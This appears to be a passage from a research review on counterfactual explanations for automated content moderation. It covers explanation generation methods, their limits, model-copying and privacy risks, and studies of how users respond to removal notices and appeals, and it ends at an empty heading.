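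Hinns and colleagues also found that auditors would often fail to detect deliberate selection, even with full access to the procedure, because ordinary variation between equally legitimate explanations was frequently larger than the traces such selection left. They recommend fixed, reproducible procedures over attempts to catch cheating afterwards. Fixed procedures would stop a platform from switching criteria to suit the case, but they would not help the woman at the bus stop, since a rule of "smallest change first" returns "a name" every time.

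How far platforms would do this is uncertain. The lender in this example is fictional, and Bordt and colleagues worked with public datasets, so both papers show that the opportunity exists but not how often anyone takes it. A platform's interests are also more mixed than a bank's in a lawsuit. It loses something when it drives away people who broke no rules, but reviews cost money, and an explanation that exposes discrimination could bring in a regulator. *To Give or Not to Give?* (2025) models a decision-maker that withholds advice on how to get a better result when withholding serves its own interests, so an institution can benefit from controlling explanations without misleading anyone.

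### Letting the user ask the questions

Huang and Grote propose letting the affected person choose, by asking the model a limited number of her own questions instead of receiving one counterfactual. Behm could have asked whether a better personality score would have got him an interview, and then whether being of another race would have. The employer could no longer satisfy him with the true but useless explanation that a PhD would have got him the job.

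Freiesleben and colleagues propose something similar under the name "what-if access", mainly so that people can test whether correcting a mistake in their data would change the decision. The person names a limited set of inputs $\mathcal{X}_{rel}$ and receives the model's estimate for each:

$$\{\hat p(x) \mid x \in \mathcal{X}_{rel}\}$$

Because the definition covers the estimate $\hat p(x)$ as well as the decision, the woman could obtain the estimates for the insult (0.93) and for the labelled version (0.62). By comparing these with the 0.91 for her own report, a reviewer would see that the classifier hardly distinguishes it from the abuse it describes until she adds a label.

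Bordt and colleagues go further and argue that an outside examiner who can query a system should ignore the provider's explanations. Checking that an explanation matches the system already requires querying it, so the examiner may as well look for bad decisions directly. On this view, the useful counterfactuals are the ones that the appellant or someone on her side chooses.

Most people would not know what to ask, though. Huang and Grote compare such people to a patient with a headache who knows all his own habits but cannot tell which of them matters until a good doctor asks the right questions. They suggest that a case worker with legal, statistical and subject knowledge could do the same for someone contesting a decision, and could help her make good use of a limited number of questions. She might test her most plausible suspicion first, or spread the questions over different kinds of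 possible error. She may still find no error, because the decision may not contain one.

Freiesleben and colleagues leave open who should supply the evidence and mediate when the two sides' interests conflict. A case worker employed by the platform would share some of the platform's reasons to steer users toward questions that are harmless to it. Barocas and colleagues raise the possibility that institutions explaining their own decisions could have a fiduciary duty, the kind of legal obligation that requires a lawyer to act in a client's interest. The same duty could apply to case workers.

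### Workload, copying and privacy

Huang and Grote, writing about jobs and medical care, concede that case workers are expensive. Moderation involves far more decisions, but the cost depends heavily on which ones qualify. Suppose one in ten people asks for help after software removes their content, and each case takes 15 minutes. Facebook's 453,083 automated removals for hateful conduct in the EU in the first half of 2025 would then require about 11,300 hours of work, or 13 people working full-time for the half-year. The roughly 98 million uploads that TikTok's software removed in the first half of 2026 would require about 2.5 million hours, or 2,700 people. A platform could much more easily afford case workers for disputes over hate speech, where context decides many cases, than for everything it removes.

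Letting people query a model also helps them copy it. For the simplest models, a single counterfactual can be enough. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and decides by whether the total is above zero. Its boundary is the set of points where

$$w \cdot x + b = 0$$

If the explanation gives the point $x'$ on the boundary closest to $x$ in straight-line distance, then the step from $x$ to $x'$ is perpendicular to the boundary and so points along $w$. This reveals the weights up to a common factor, which doesn't affect any decision, and an attacker can then compute $b = -w \cdot x'$. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports this result and adds that distances that sum the changes in each feature, such as the one Wachter and colleagues suggested, reveal less, so an attacker needs $p + 1$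 counterfactuals for a model with $p$ features. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) shows that attackers can also exactly reconstruct decision trees and models that combine many trees.

Platforms use larger models than these, and nobody will recover a large language model's weights from ten answers, but an inexact copy can still be useful. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy attacks that use explanations, describes an attack that needed about 1,000 queries to build a copy that agreed with the original in about 93% of cases on a standard income-prediction dataset. Returning several diverse counterfactuals per query, which helps appellants, made copying even easier. A limit of ten questions per removed post would stop one person from asking 1,000, but a hundred cooperating accounts could still do it.

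Privacy is another reason to limit how many questions an appellant can ask. A model's answers can reveal something about the people in its training data, and Huang and Grote note that the known protections work only if the number of queries is small. But a tighter limit also lowers the chance that an appellant finds what she needs, and Huang and Grote would set it according to what is at stake for her. Showing her a real post that stayed up, instead of an invented variation, would sometimes be more convincing, but it could expose another user's words.

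### Whether explanations teach people to get around the rules

Platforms have long cited the risk of gaming as a reason to say little about how they moderate. In *Content Moderation Futures* (2025), an interview study, one participant described companies as "afraid of the bad actors who game their systems". Participants widely agreed that users lose trust in a platform when this secrecy keeps them from knowing which rule they broke.

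The objection has some force in the running example. The explanation about the added sentence is the most useful to the woman, but it is also the one a platform would least like to publish, since people who do intend an insult would read it too. Barocas and colleagues describe gaming as changing a feature without changing the thing it stands for. A borrower who pays off a debt becomes a better risk, but one who hides it does not. Similarly, someone who drops a slur from an insult has partly complied with the rule, which the platform should welcome, but someone who conveys the same abuse in a form the classifier misses has not.

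Users already adapt to moderation without counterfactual explanations. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026), an audit of chat on the gaming platform, found that users responded to moderation by changing their language and trying again. The audit did not test whether explanations make this more common, and there seems to be no direct evidence on that point. Users learn anyway from seeing which posts stay up, so a platform that cites gaming as a reason to withhold explanations is relying on a plausible guess about how much more they would learn from explanations.

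Recent theoretical work deals mainly with related questions. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) examines which explanations are safe for people who will act on them, and concludes that recommending an action cannot mislead them in the way other explanations can. This result protects recipients but does not address a platform's worry about telling them too much. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) shows that advice can stop working when many rejected applicants follow it, because the data change and a model refitted to them may no longer accept what the advice recommended. If abusers and victims both followed the platform's advice about labelling a report, the next classifier might give the label less weight and again remove posts by honest users who relied on it.

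Wachter and colleagues argued that a lender should honour a counterfactual as a promise, even if its model has changed by the time the applicant returns. A lender can do this for one person who has actually raised her income. But a platform that did the same would be promising to allow a particular wording from anyone, including people who mean it as an insult.

A platform could lower the risk by accepting questions only from someone appealing a removal, only about that post, and only a few times. These limits would barely affect someone who appeals occasionally, but anyone trying to map the system would need many removals, each of which counts against an account. They would work less well against organised groups. Huang and Grote add that people who are already well placed are better able to exploit what they learn about a model, which would leave ordinary victims of abuse with the least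 benefit.

Alternatively, the answers could go only to the reviewer. The woman would write in her appeal that she was reporting abuse and ask for the comparison with the insult. The reviewer would run the test and see both scores. She would get a better review, and abusers would learn almost nothing because appellants would not receive any scores. However, she couldn't check that the reviewer ran the test, and if the reviewer works for the platform, the platform would again control which comparison is made. An independent reviewer avoids that problem, but would need access to the version of the classifier used on the day of the removal, because a later version might score the post differently.

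## Experiments on generating counterfactuals for moderation models

A reviewer with access to the classifier can test rewordings by hand, but a platform that wants to put a counterfactual in every notice needs software to find them. Each counterfactual must be readable and accurate for the platform's own model. Researchers have built software that generates counterfactuals for text classifiers since about 2020, and on simple tasks it now almost always finds an edit that changes the decision. However, the usual quality measures do not show whether the edit would help anyone appeal.

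### How software finds the edit

Take the post "A man called me X while I waited for the bus", which scores 0.91 against a threshold of 0.80. A typical search goes like this:

1. Find the influential words. The program can delete each word in turn and record how far the score drops. With access to the model's internals, it can instead calculate how sensitive the score is to each word. The slur comes out far ahead.
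2. Propose edits. A second model, the editor, rewrites the sentence at those words and produces candidates such as "a name", "over" or "an idiot".
3. Run the moderation model on each candidate.
4. Among the candidates that score below 0.80, keep the smallest one that reads like ordinary English. If there are none, go back to step 2 and allow a larger change.

An early version of this method, *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (2020), trains the editor to restore missing words. It blanks out the words that matter most to the classifier and gives the editor the remaining text and the correct label. To explain a new decision, it blanks out part of the text and gives the editor the opposite label, so that the editor fills the gap with words that suit that label. Another early system, Polyjuice, uses GPT-2, an early language model, trained on existing pairs of original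 and altered sentences. It uses the classifier only to filter the variations after generating them. For that reason, *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey, questions how well the method explains the classifier. For an appellant, it doesn't matter how the edit was produced, as long as the classifier decides the edited version differently.

Newer methods use a general-purpose LLM to make the edits. *FitCF* (2025) gives the LLM the influential words and instructs it to make minimal changes that alter the category. *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) adds a loop. If the first edit fails, the LLM receives feedback, such as the classifier's remaining confidence or the words that still influence it most, and tries again. The loop ends at the first successful edit because further rounds can undo it.

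The number of drafts needed for hate speech looks manageable. Facebook automated 453,083 hateful-conduct removals in the EU in half a year. One draft and five revisions for each would make about 2.7 million drafts, or 15,000 a day. Facebook could reduce this number by generating drafts only for users who appeal.

### Measuring the edits

The basic measure is the flip rate, the share of edited texts that get a different decision from the original:

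$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i') \neq f(x_i)\big]$$

The bracket counts 1 when the model $f$ decides the edited text $x_i'$ differently from the original $x_i$, and 0 otherwise. Edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, convert it into a closeness score, where 1 means that nothing changed:

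$$\text{closeness} = 1 - \frac{\text{edit distance}(x, x')}{\max(|x|, |x'|)}$$

Replacing the slur with "a name" takes two word edits (one replacement and one insertion) and gives a 12-word post, so its closeness is $1 - 2/12 = 0.83$. Adding "I am reporting what he said" takes six edits and gives a 17-word post, with a closeness of 0.65. Both closeness and a plain count of changed words favour the first version, which is useless in an appeal.

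The usual measure of fluency is perplexity, which is low when a language model finds each word likely given the words before it:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})\Big)$$

A text whose words each had a one-in-40 chance has a perplexity of 40.

Fluency needs to be measured separately because an edit can flip a classifier's decision and still produce nonsense. *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (2024) notes that methods from research on attacking classifiers flip the output with few edits but tend to produce implausible text. Even a simple deletion can give a true but baffling result. In *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026), a language model produced toxic text in 24 of 100 continuations of a prompt that began "A Florida teacher was suspended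 last month for forcing a", and in none when the word "for" was masked. The study concerns text generators, but a moderation notice saying "without the word 'for', your post would have stayed up" would be just as puzzling.

### Edits that flip hate-speech and toxicity models

Some recent experiments on moderation-type models apply an edit chosen in advance to many texts. They show which small edits change current models' decisions.

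Replacing "you" with "they" can stop a model from flagging a comment as toxic. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, had Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 rate comments from news sites that human raters had already judged. Haiku rated "I recommend you also read this awesome article" as toxic, but not the same sentence with "they". Yue and Vance then made this substitution in 1,500 replies from deep in discussion threads, each of which fewer than a fifth of its human raters had called toxic. The share of replies flagged fell from 28.4% to 19.5% for Haiku and from 33.6% to 21.9% for Sonnet. Changing the pronoun is therefore a true counterfactual for about a third of the flags.

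A user who learned this about her own comment could demand a review on the same grounds as the man whose post would have stayed up if it had said "straight" instead of "gay", because no ordinary rule forbids addressing people.

The same experiments show two limits on one-word explanations. First, when Yue and Vance relabelled a sample in a later batch, 2.4% of Haiku's flags changed, so an explanation for a borderline post may be true on one run and false on the next. Second, a change to one word may explain fewer decisions if platforms give their models more context. Haiku flags more comments the deeper they are in a thread, although human raters do not. Rewriting the pronouns removed two thirds of this error when Haiku was given each comment alone. When it was also given the comment above, rewriting the pronouns in both removed only a quarter of the error among replies where either comment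 addressed someone.

Changing the target of a hateful sentence can also flip the result. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) filled 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, a test suite for hate-speech detection, with seven groups, including women, Muslims and immigrants. The four recent LLMs they tested all agreed closely with the human labels (balanced accuracy of at least 0.95). But swapping only the group changed the verdict on 10.5% of the hateful templates for Hy4 Preview, 6.2% for DeepSeek Flash, 2.2% for GLM-5.3-Flash and 0.9% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Hy4 and DeepSeek missed hateful statements about women more often than identical statements about other groups. As with the insult to one religion, such flips give the author of a removed post no grounds for having it restored.

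A further measure by Kalyvas and colleagues would work against appellants. It rewards edits to words that people had marked as relevant to the correct label:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{edits to relevant words}}{\text{all edits}}$$

This makes sense if the aim is a model that relies on the same evidence as people do. But the pronoun edit to the comment about the awesome article would score zero, even though it is the edit that reveals a mistake. A platform that tuned its explanations to score well on this measure would tend to show users the edits that make its decisions look reasonable.

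Methods that search for their own edits have mostly been tested on other kinds of text. Wang and colleagues used BERT, a smaller language model, as the classifier and Llama 3.3 70B as the editor. The table compares a single attempt with the loop that combines all their types of feedback. Similarity compares numerical representations of the meanings of the original and edited texts, and 1 means identical.

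| Task | Single attempt: flip rate | Similarity | Loop: flip rate | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 92.4% | 0.87 | 100% | 0.90 |
| News articles, by topic | 41.6% | 0.71 | 97.5% | 0.46 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (first sentence edited) | 40.2% | 0.90 | 59.2% | 0.86 |

Film reviews are easy because a few words express the verdict, and posts with an obvious slur probably resemble them. On news articles, the loop succeeded by rewriting much of the text. A post that insults a group by implication, with no single offensive word, may also need extensive rewriting, and the result would not explain why the original was removed. On the third task, the loop found no counterfactual for two in five cases. A platform would then have to tell the user that its search had failed, which doesn't mean that no such edit exists.

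### Asking the model for its own counterfactual

A platform that moderates with an LLM could ask the model what change would have altered its decision, instead of searching for one. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) calls the answer a self-generated counterfactual explanation. Kalyvas and colleagues tested ten open models on film reviews and sentence pairs. Each model classified a text, edited it to reverse its decision, and then classified the edited version. The smallest Llama model, with one billion parameters, reversed its decision on 3% of the film reviews, and the 70-billion version did so on 82%. Across all settings, each doubling in model size raised the reversal rate by about 12 percentage points.

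Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, could also check whether the edits were the smallest possible, because they used simple tables and ran each of seven models on every possible combination of values. In one table, for example, the models predicted from age and education whether a person earns more than $50,000. When asked for a counterfactual on the income data, the models gave edits that changed their decision 97% of the time but were far larger than necessary. On housing data, OpenAI's o3 was asked for a house that it would price above $1.5 million, and in 46% of cases it returned the largest house in the dataset, with the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. When the models were asked for the smallest change, the edits became too small, and the share that changed the decision on the income data fell to 36%.

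This was not random variation, since 91% of one model's failed edits failed every time when the researchers reran it with 50 different wordings of the income question. The two papers are compatible, because Kalyvas and colleagues measured how close an edit was to the original but not whether a smaller edit existed. Neither paper used moderation data. Newer models may do better, although Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general ability and its results on this task.

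For moderation, the unprompted habit is like telling the woman that her post would have stayed up if she had written only about waiting for the bus. The other failure is more harmful, because a user who follows the advice will have her post removed again. A platform can avoid this by running the edited post through the moderation model before suggesting the edit to the user.

### Why a stated reason may be wrong

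Platforms may prefer an explanation in prose. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* first got a decision from the model, then asked in a further message for two or three sentences of justification and exact quotations from the policy. Because the model already has its verdict when it writes its reasons, they may fit the verdict and the policy well even if they don't describe what led to it.

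Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, give a clear example of an unfaithful explanation. They asked GPT-3.5 a hundred times whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman, each with some good qualities, was better qualified as a nurse. It picked the woman 74% of the time and gave reasons such as age and skills, never gender. When they swapped the genders and changed nothing else, GPT-3.5 picked the older candidate, now the woman, 70% of the time, and again never gave gender as a reason.

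They turn this into a measurement for each question $x$:

$$\text{faithfulness}(x) = \text{corr}\big(\text{CE}(x),\, \text{EE}(x)\big)$$

CE lists how far the model's answers shift when an experimenter changes each concept in the question, such as gender or age. EE lists how often the model's explanations cite each concept as a reason. A high correlation between CE and EE means that the explanations mostly mention the concepts that affect the model's answers.

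Similarly, in Wang and Song's test, Hy4 allowed "I really can't stand women like you". Its explanation was that the sentence expressed personal dislike of an individual. It classified the same sentence about trans people as hate speech against a group. The first explanation applies equally to the second sentence, so it cannot account for the different verdicts. Adding a definition of hate speech that lists sex as a protected characteristic did not remove the difference.

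Self-explanations still carry some information. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) gave a model's explanations to a separate predictor, which had to guess the same model's answers to related questions. The explanations helped for every model tested. But in one comparison in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), the benefit came mostly from a greater willingness to guess. Showing explanations raised the share of questions guessed correctly from 48% to 71%, while the share of questions guessed at all rose from 62% to 94%. Accuracy among the guesses made stayed about the same (77% before, 76% after).

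Running an edited post through the model directly tests a claim about the decision. The test is valid only if it uses the same model version, instructions, surrounding comments and threshold as on the day of removal, and runs in a fresh conversation so that the earlier verdict does not influence the new one. If results vary between runs, the platform should repeat the test and report the share of runs in which the post stays up. Even then, a changed decision proves only that this edit would have been enough to keep the post up.

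An unfaithful reason can still be useful in an appeal. MiniMax wrongly flagged 27 of 173 test sentences that quote hate speech to oppose it. Its reasons acknowledged the quotation, in one case with the words "even though it is presented as a quotation". If the woman's notice included those words, she could point to the rule that allows people to recount abuse, even if the words did not describe how the model reached its decision. Such a reason would help her more than the counterfactual about "a name".

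### Changing the tone, target or dialect

Many useful questions concern a property of the whole text. A user may want to know what the score would have been if only the tone, the target or the dialect had changed. For one text, the causal effect of changing a concept from $c$ to $c'$ is

$$\text{effect}(x, c \to c') = f(x_{c \to c'}) - f(x)$$

where $x_{c \to c'}$ is the text as it would have been with that one concept changed. Turning the woman's report into an insult moves the score from 0.91 to 0.93, an effect of 0.02. Removing the slur has an effect of −0.56.

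The counterfactual text $x_{c \to c'}$ is hard to write. For *CEBaB* (2022), a benchmark for testing explanation methods, people rewrote restaurant reviews to change one concept at a time. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) report in *LIBERTy* that, on CEBaB, many popular explanation methods often estimated the effects of such changes no better than a simple comparison of existing texts. Their own benchmark covers disease detection, CV screening and the prediction of workplace violence. They specify how the concepts influence each other, have an LLM write a text from them, then change one concept and have the LLM write the text again with all other inputs fixed. Existing explanation methods still left much room for improvement on this benchmark. Some LLMs, including GPT-4o, barely reacted to demographic traits, perhaps because of later training against bias.

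Real posts do not come with such a specification, so a platform would have to rewrite them, and a rewrite can change more than intended. *RATE* (2024) shows this by rewriting a text a second time to reverse the first change. If the rewrites had changed only the target concept, the scores should have returned to their original values, but they did not.

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes 2019 work in which models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. Ghimire (2025) found in *How AI Fails* that one widely used toxicity model scored such text 1.8 times as toxic on average as text in Standard American English. This average does not show what an individual user's post would have scored in the other dialect.

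*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) comes closer to an answer. The researchers had an LLM translate 17,479 tweets into Standard American English and back. They focused on tweets whose original and back-translation got the same label, which suggests that translation had not changed the content. Even then, the label changed with the dialect for 13% to 48% of tweets, depending on the model. The labels were for sentiment (positive, negative or neutral), so toxicity results could differ. A user who learned that her post would have stayed up in Standard American English would have a strong case for review, but she or a reviewer who speaks the dialect should first confirm that the translation means the same thing.

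### Decisions that no edit of the text explains

Software also removes posts for reasons other than their wording. Huang and Grote warn that counterfactuals may not be a useful way to give a person the information they need. A true counterfactual still exists for these removals, but it has to change something other than the words. The statements below are invented examples.

| What drove the decision | A truthful counterfactual | What the user could dispute |
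|---|---|---|
| A match with a stored file | "Your picture would have stayed up if it had not matched an item on our list of banned images." | The match, the item's place on the list, or the context of this use |
| Account history | "We would have removed this post but not suspended you if your account had no violation from March." | The violation in March |
| Number of reports | "Your post would have stayed up if fewer than 20 people had reported it." | Whether the reports were honest and whether the post breaks any rule |
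| Picture and caption together | "The picture alone or the caption alone would have stayed up." | How the platform interpreted the combination |
| Speech in a video | "Your video would have stayed up without the word at 0:42 in our automatic transcript." | The transcript |

Several of these would help more than the counterfactual about the slur, because they contain information the user could not have found in her own post. Someone who learns that a violation from March led to the suspension can appeal that earlier decision. The statement about reports would be the riskiest to publish, since a hostile group could learn from it how many accounts it needs. The platform could give the number only to the reviewer.

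A platform can run the moderation model separately on a picture and its caption. If either alone leads to removal, the notice should name it. If the model also generates an explanation of which part triggered the decision, the platform should check it with the same test.

When either of two causes would have been enough to remove a post, a counterfactual that changes only one of them is false. Suppose a picture matches a banned file and the classifier would also have removed it. Then "without the match, your picture would have stayed up" is false, and so is the same statement about the classifier. A true counterfactual has to change both. The causal explanation "we removed your picture because it matched this file" is simpler and tells the user where to start her appeal, but she also needs to know about the classifier, or she may disprove the match and still lose.

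An LLM's decision depends on its written instructions as well as on the post. When Wang and Song added HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt, Hy4 missed 13 hateful statements about immigrants that it had previously caught, because the definition did not list immigrants. The woman's platform could run a similar test by adding the exception for recounting abuse to the model's instructions and checking her post again. If the post then stays up and the published rules already contain that exception, the platform gave its model an incomplete version of its own rules. She could not discover this by editing her post, so the platform would have to disclose the instructions or an independent reviewer would have to run the comparison.

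## Studies of how users and moderators respond to explanations and appeals

A true and readable counterfactual must also be useful to the person who gets it. Suppose the notice to the woman at the bus stop says, correctly, that her post would have stayed up with "a name" in place of the slur. She might then understand the removal better, feel more fairly treated, decide to appeal, or win the appeal. These outcomes don't always occur together. She could know exactly which word caused the removal and still feel insulted by the explanation, or win an appeal by clicking a button without knowing anything about the classifier.

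Researchers have covered the four very unevenly where counterfactuals are concerned:

| Outcome | What a study can record | Measured for counterfactuals? |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Whether people can predict the system's decision on another case | Yes, but not for moderation |
| Feeling fairly treated | Ratings of fairness, trust or satisfaction | Trust and satisfaction, but not for moderation |
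| Deciding to appeal | Whether people file an appeal | Apparently never |
| Winning | Whether a reviewer reverses the decision | Only indirectly, by showing counterfactuals to reviewers |

### Understanding the decision

Many people whose posts are removed do not know why. In *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019) surveyed 907 users of Reddit, where volunteers moderate individual communities, a few hours after each had a post removed. They found that 37% did not understand the reason, 29% expressed some frustration, and only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate. Reddit did not automatically notify users of removals, so some could find out only by noticing that their post was missing from the community's front page. A one-line causal explanation would have given most of these people the information they lacked, and the survey provides no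 evidence that a counterfactual would have done so better.

*Features of Explainability* (2022) compares counterfactual and causal explanations in a controlled study. The 127 volunteers saw a simple AI system's decisions with counterfactual explanations, causal explanations or plain descriptions, and then predicted its decisions themselves. Counterfactuals made the predictions more accurate than plain descriptions did, but no more accurate than causal explanations did. The volunteers were still more satisfied with the counterfactuals and trusted them more. A platform that chose its explanations by asking users which they liked could therefore settle on counterfactuals even if users understood its decisions no better than with causal explanations.

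The volunteers also did better with features that fall into categories than with features that vary by degree. This is somewhat encouraging for moderation, where the changed feature is often whether a word is present.

Most other studies that show counterfactuals to people concern recourse. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) summarises these studies and reports that people generally find a counterfactual easier to act on than a list of influential features, especially after an unfavourable decision, but that a counterfactual that doesn't fit their needs may be worse than the list. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) argues that researchers have rarely checked their quality measures with real people. For example, advising a loan applicant who has only a high school diploma to get a master's degree can score well on closeness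 but be useless in practice. Participants in the paper's own study chose between several pieces of advice and gave their reasons. People in recourse studies judge how well they could adapt to a decision, so the results are weak evidence of how someone who thinks the decision was wrong would respond.

### Feeling fairly treated

In the best-known experiment on moderation appeals, *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) gave people an unfavourable moderation decision and different ways to appeal it. Compared with a version that had no appeal, none of the appeal designs made the decision seem more fair, accountable or trustworthy, or made people feel more in control.

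The setting explains part of this. *AppealMod* (Atreja, Im and colleagues, 2023) points out that the scenarios were hypothetical and that nothing participants wrote could change the outcome. The experiment therefore shows that a chance to write an appeal does not console people who then lose a made-up case, but it can't show how people feel about an appeal they might win. In their appeals, some participants defended the post, while others objected to automated decisions, to the platform's inconsistency, or to moderation itself. A counterfactual would answer none of these objections, and people who object to automated decisions would be getting another automated message.

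*Common sense or censorship* (Gonçalves, Weber and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 2,870 people in representative samples from the United States, the Netherlands and Portugal. Each participant judged the removal of somebody else's comment, which contained either hate speech or profanity. The moderator was a person or an algorithm, and the message gave no reason, a link to the community guidelines, or a specific reason. The link to the guidelines lowered people's trust and made the outcome seem less fair. Contrary to what the researchers expected, people rated the algorithm as more transparent than the human moderator, especially when neither gave a reason.

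The experiment is large and preregistered, meaning that the researchers fixed their hypotheses in advance. But its participants were bystanders who had not been moderated themselves, and the specific reasons it tested ("this comment contained hate speech") are not counterfactuals. The results support specific notices over general ones but don't show which kind of specific notice is best.

*Content Moderation Justice and Fairness on Social Media* (Cai, Patel and colleagues, 2024) also set out to study explanations, but its experiment held the explanation constant. Two hundred American users of Reddit and Twitter each read four invented cases, all naming the policy the post had violated. The cases differed in the platform, in whether the post was illegal, and in whether its author got a warning or a permanent ban. For racist or sexist posts that were legal, people rated the fairness of the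 two warnings at 4.26 and 4.21 out of 5, and of the two bans at 3.65 and 3.83. Participants were again judging what happened to someone else, but if the pattern carries over to users' own cases, the size of the penalty may affect their sense of fairness more than the notice does.

Users' judgments of a moderation decision also depend somewhat on who makes it. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) showed American Facebook users moderation decisions randomly attributed to paid contractors, algorithms, expert panels or juries of users. They saw benefits in expert oversight, but concluded that any process will meet resistance from people who disagree with its results. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) concludes from earlier research that simply having a human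 overseer may not make an algorithmic decision seem fairer.

Jhaver and colleagues found that, among users whose posts had actually been removed, those who received an explanation were more likely to call the removal fair and to say they would post again. This correlation may not be causal, because communities that explain removals may also have clearer rules and more patient moderators. The researchers also could not check whether any of the removals were justified.

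That last gap matters a lot for appeals. When a removal was right, an explanation that makes it feel fair is good for everybody. When it was wrong, the same explanation may persuade the user to accept a mistake. If the notice about "a name" convinces the woman at the bus stop that she should have chosen her words better, she will rate the decision as fairer, but her post will stay removed. In studies that report only perceived fairness, this would appear as a success.

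### Deciding to appeal

The evidence on why people do or do not appeal comes from surveys and interviews. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) reports Sarah Myers West's survey of 519 social media users who had experienced moderation, of whom 230 had appealed and 245 had not. Some of those who had not appealed did not know how, and others expected no answer. Those who had appealed complained that the platform let them appeal but gave no instructions, that nobody replied, or that no human seemed to be involved. A better explanation of the decision would not help with any of these problems.

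An appeal form that gives users no space to state their reasons is a further obstacle. One participant in *Content Moderation Futures* had heard from other creators that TikTok's form no longer asked "Tell us why you're appealing." This account is second-hand, and the form may have changed again since the interview study appeared in 2025. Participants in the 2020 appeals experiment did write in such a field, although many real users leave it empty.

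People who have lost whole accounts describe worse problems. *'Dysfunctional' appeals and failures of algorithmic justice in Instagram and TikTok* (Are, 2025) reports interviews with users in fields such as activism, sex work and sex education whose accounts or content the platforms had taken down. The users found the appeals opaque and unjust, and transgender users and sex workers faced particular barriers to getting accounts back. The study also found gaps that leave room for discrimination, fraud and scams. Because the interviews were with people the system had failed, they can show where it fails but not how often.

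The most direct test of whether explanations help people contest decisions comes from outside moderation. *Contestability on the Margins* asked people in marginalised communities in the United States and India about public services, from the first application to the appeal. People needed to know why an office had turned them down, but this was not enough, because some were afraid to challenge the office and some had no access to legal knowledge. Less is usually at stake when a post is removed, so users may be less afraid to appeal. But a user who depends on her account for income, or worries that an appeal will draw attention to her other posts, may still be afraid.

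Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Contestability For Content Moderation*, asked users what they would want instead. In June 2020 they ran nine online workshops with 33 participants who were people of colour, LGBTQ+ users or artists, groups whose posts platforms have often removed by mistake. One of the real cases they discussed closely resembles the bus stop post. Francie Latour was shopping for groceries when a man shouted a racist epithet at her two young sons. She described it on Facebook and repeated his words. Facebook deleted the post within 20 minutes, after only two friends had responded, with a brief message that it violated the platform's standards.

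Latour already knew which words had set off the removal. She lost the chance for her friends to support her, and restoring the post a week later would have repaired little of that. The participants' own designs fell into three groups: more representation of people like themselves in how platforms decide, better communication, and more compassion. The workshops, of two to six people each, produced these designs but did not test them, so nobody knows whether they would lead to more appeals or better ones. An explanation of a single decision would provide only part of the communication the participants asked for. *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) similarly treats a person's need for information as separate from the need for a workable procedure.

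### Posting again instead of appealing

The studies with the largest samples follow what people post after a removal. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver and two colleagues, 2019) examined how removal explanations related to users' later behaviour in a sample of 32 million Reddit posts. Moderators were less likely to remove later posts by users who had received an explanation. Explanations from bots worked about as well as those from people.

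Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, have since followed 9.3 million Reddit users through 11.8 million moderation events between 2021 and 2025. They compare each user's posting before and after a removal and compute two probabilities. The probability of self-censorship rises as posting drops, and reaches one half when someone posts at about 16% of the earlier rate. The probability of resistance rises with the share of later posts that moderators remove. Compliance is what remains:

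$$P(\text{compliance}) = \big(1 - P(\text{self-censorship})\big) \times \big(1 - P(\text{resistance})\big)$$

Removals by bots led to the highest compliance and the lowest self-censorship. Users went quiet most often after a message from a shared moderation-team account. The effects of wording were less consistent. Longer explanations were associated with less resistance after routine violations but could backfire after serious ones. The results for only 33 of the 480 combinations of wording and circumstances the researchers tested remained statistically significant after they corrected for chance findings.

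Zhou and colleagues observed what moderators chose to do, so bots may have handled the easier cases. They sampled only removals that came with a comment to the user, so they cannot compare explaining a removal with saying nothing.

A deeper problem is that compliance measures recourse and leaves out appeals. If the woman gives in and reposts with "a name", she counts as compliant, and so does an abuser who has found a spelling that the filter misses. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work could not distinguish acceptance of the rules from circumvention. An explanation could score very well on compliance by teaching people to write around a faulty classifier, which would also hide the fault.

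### Winning an appeal

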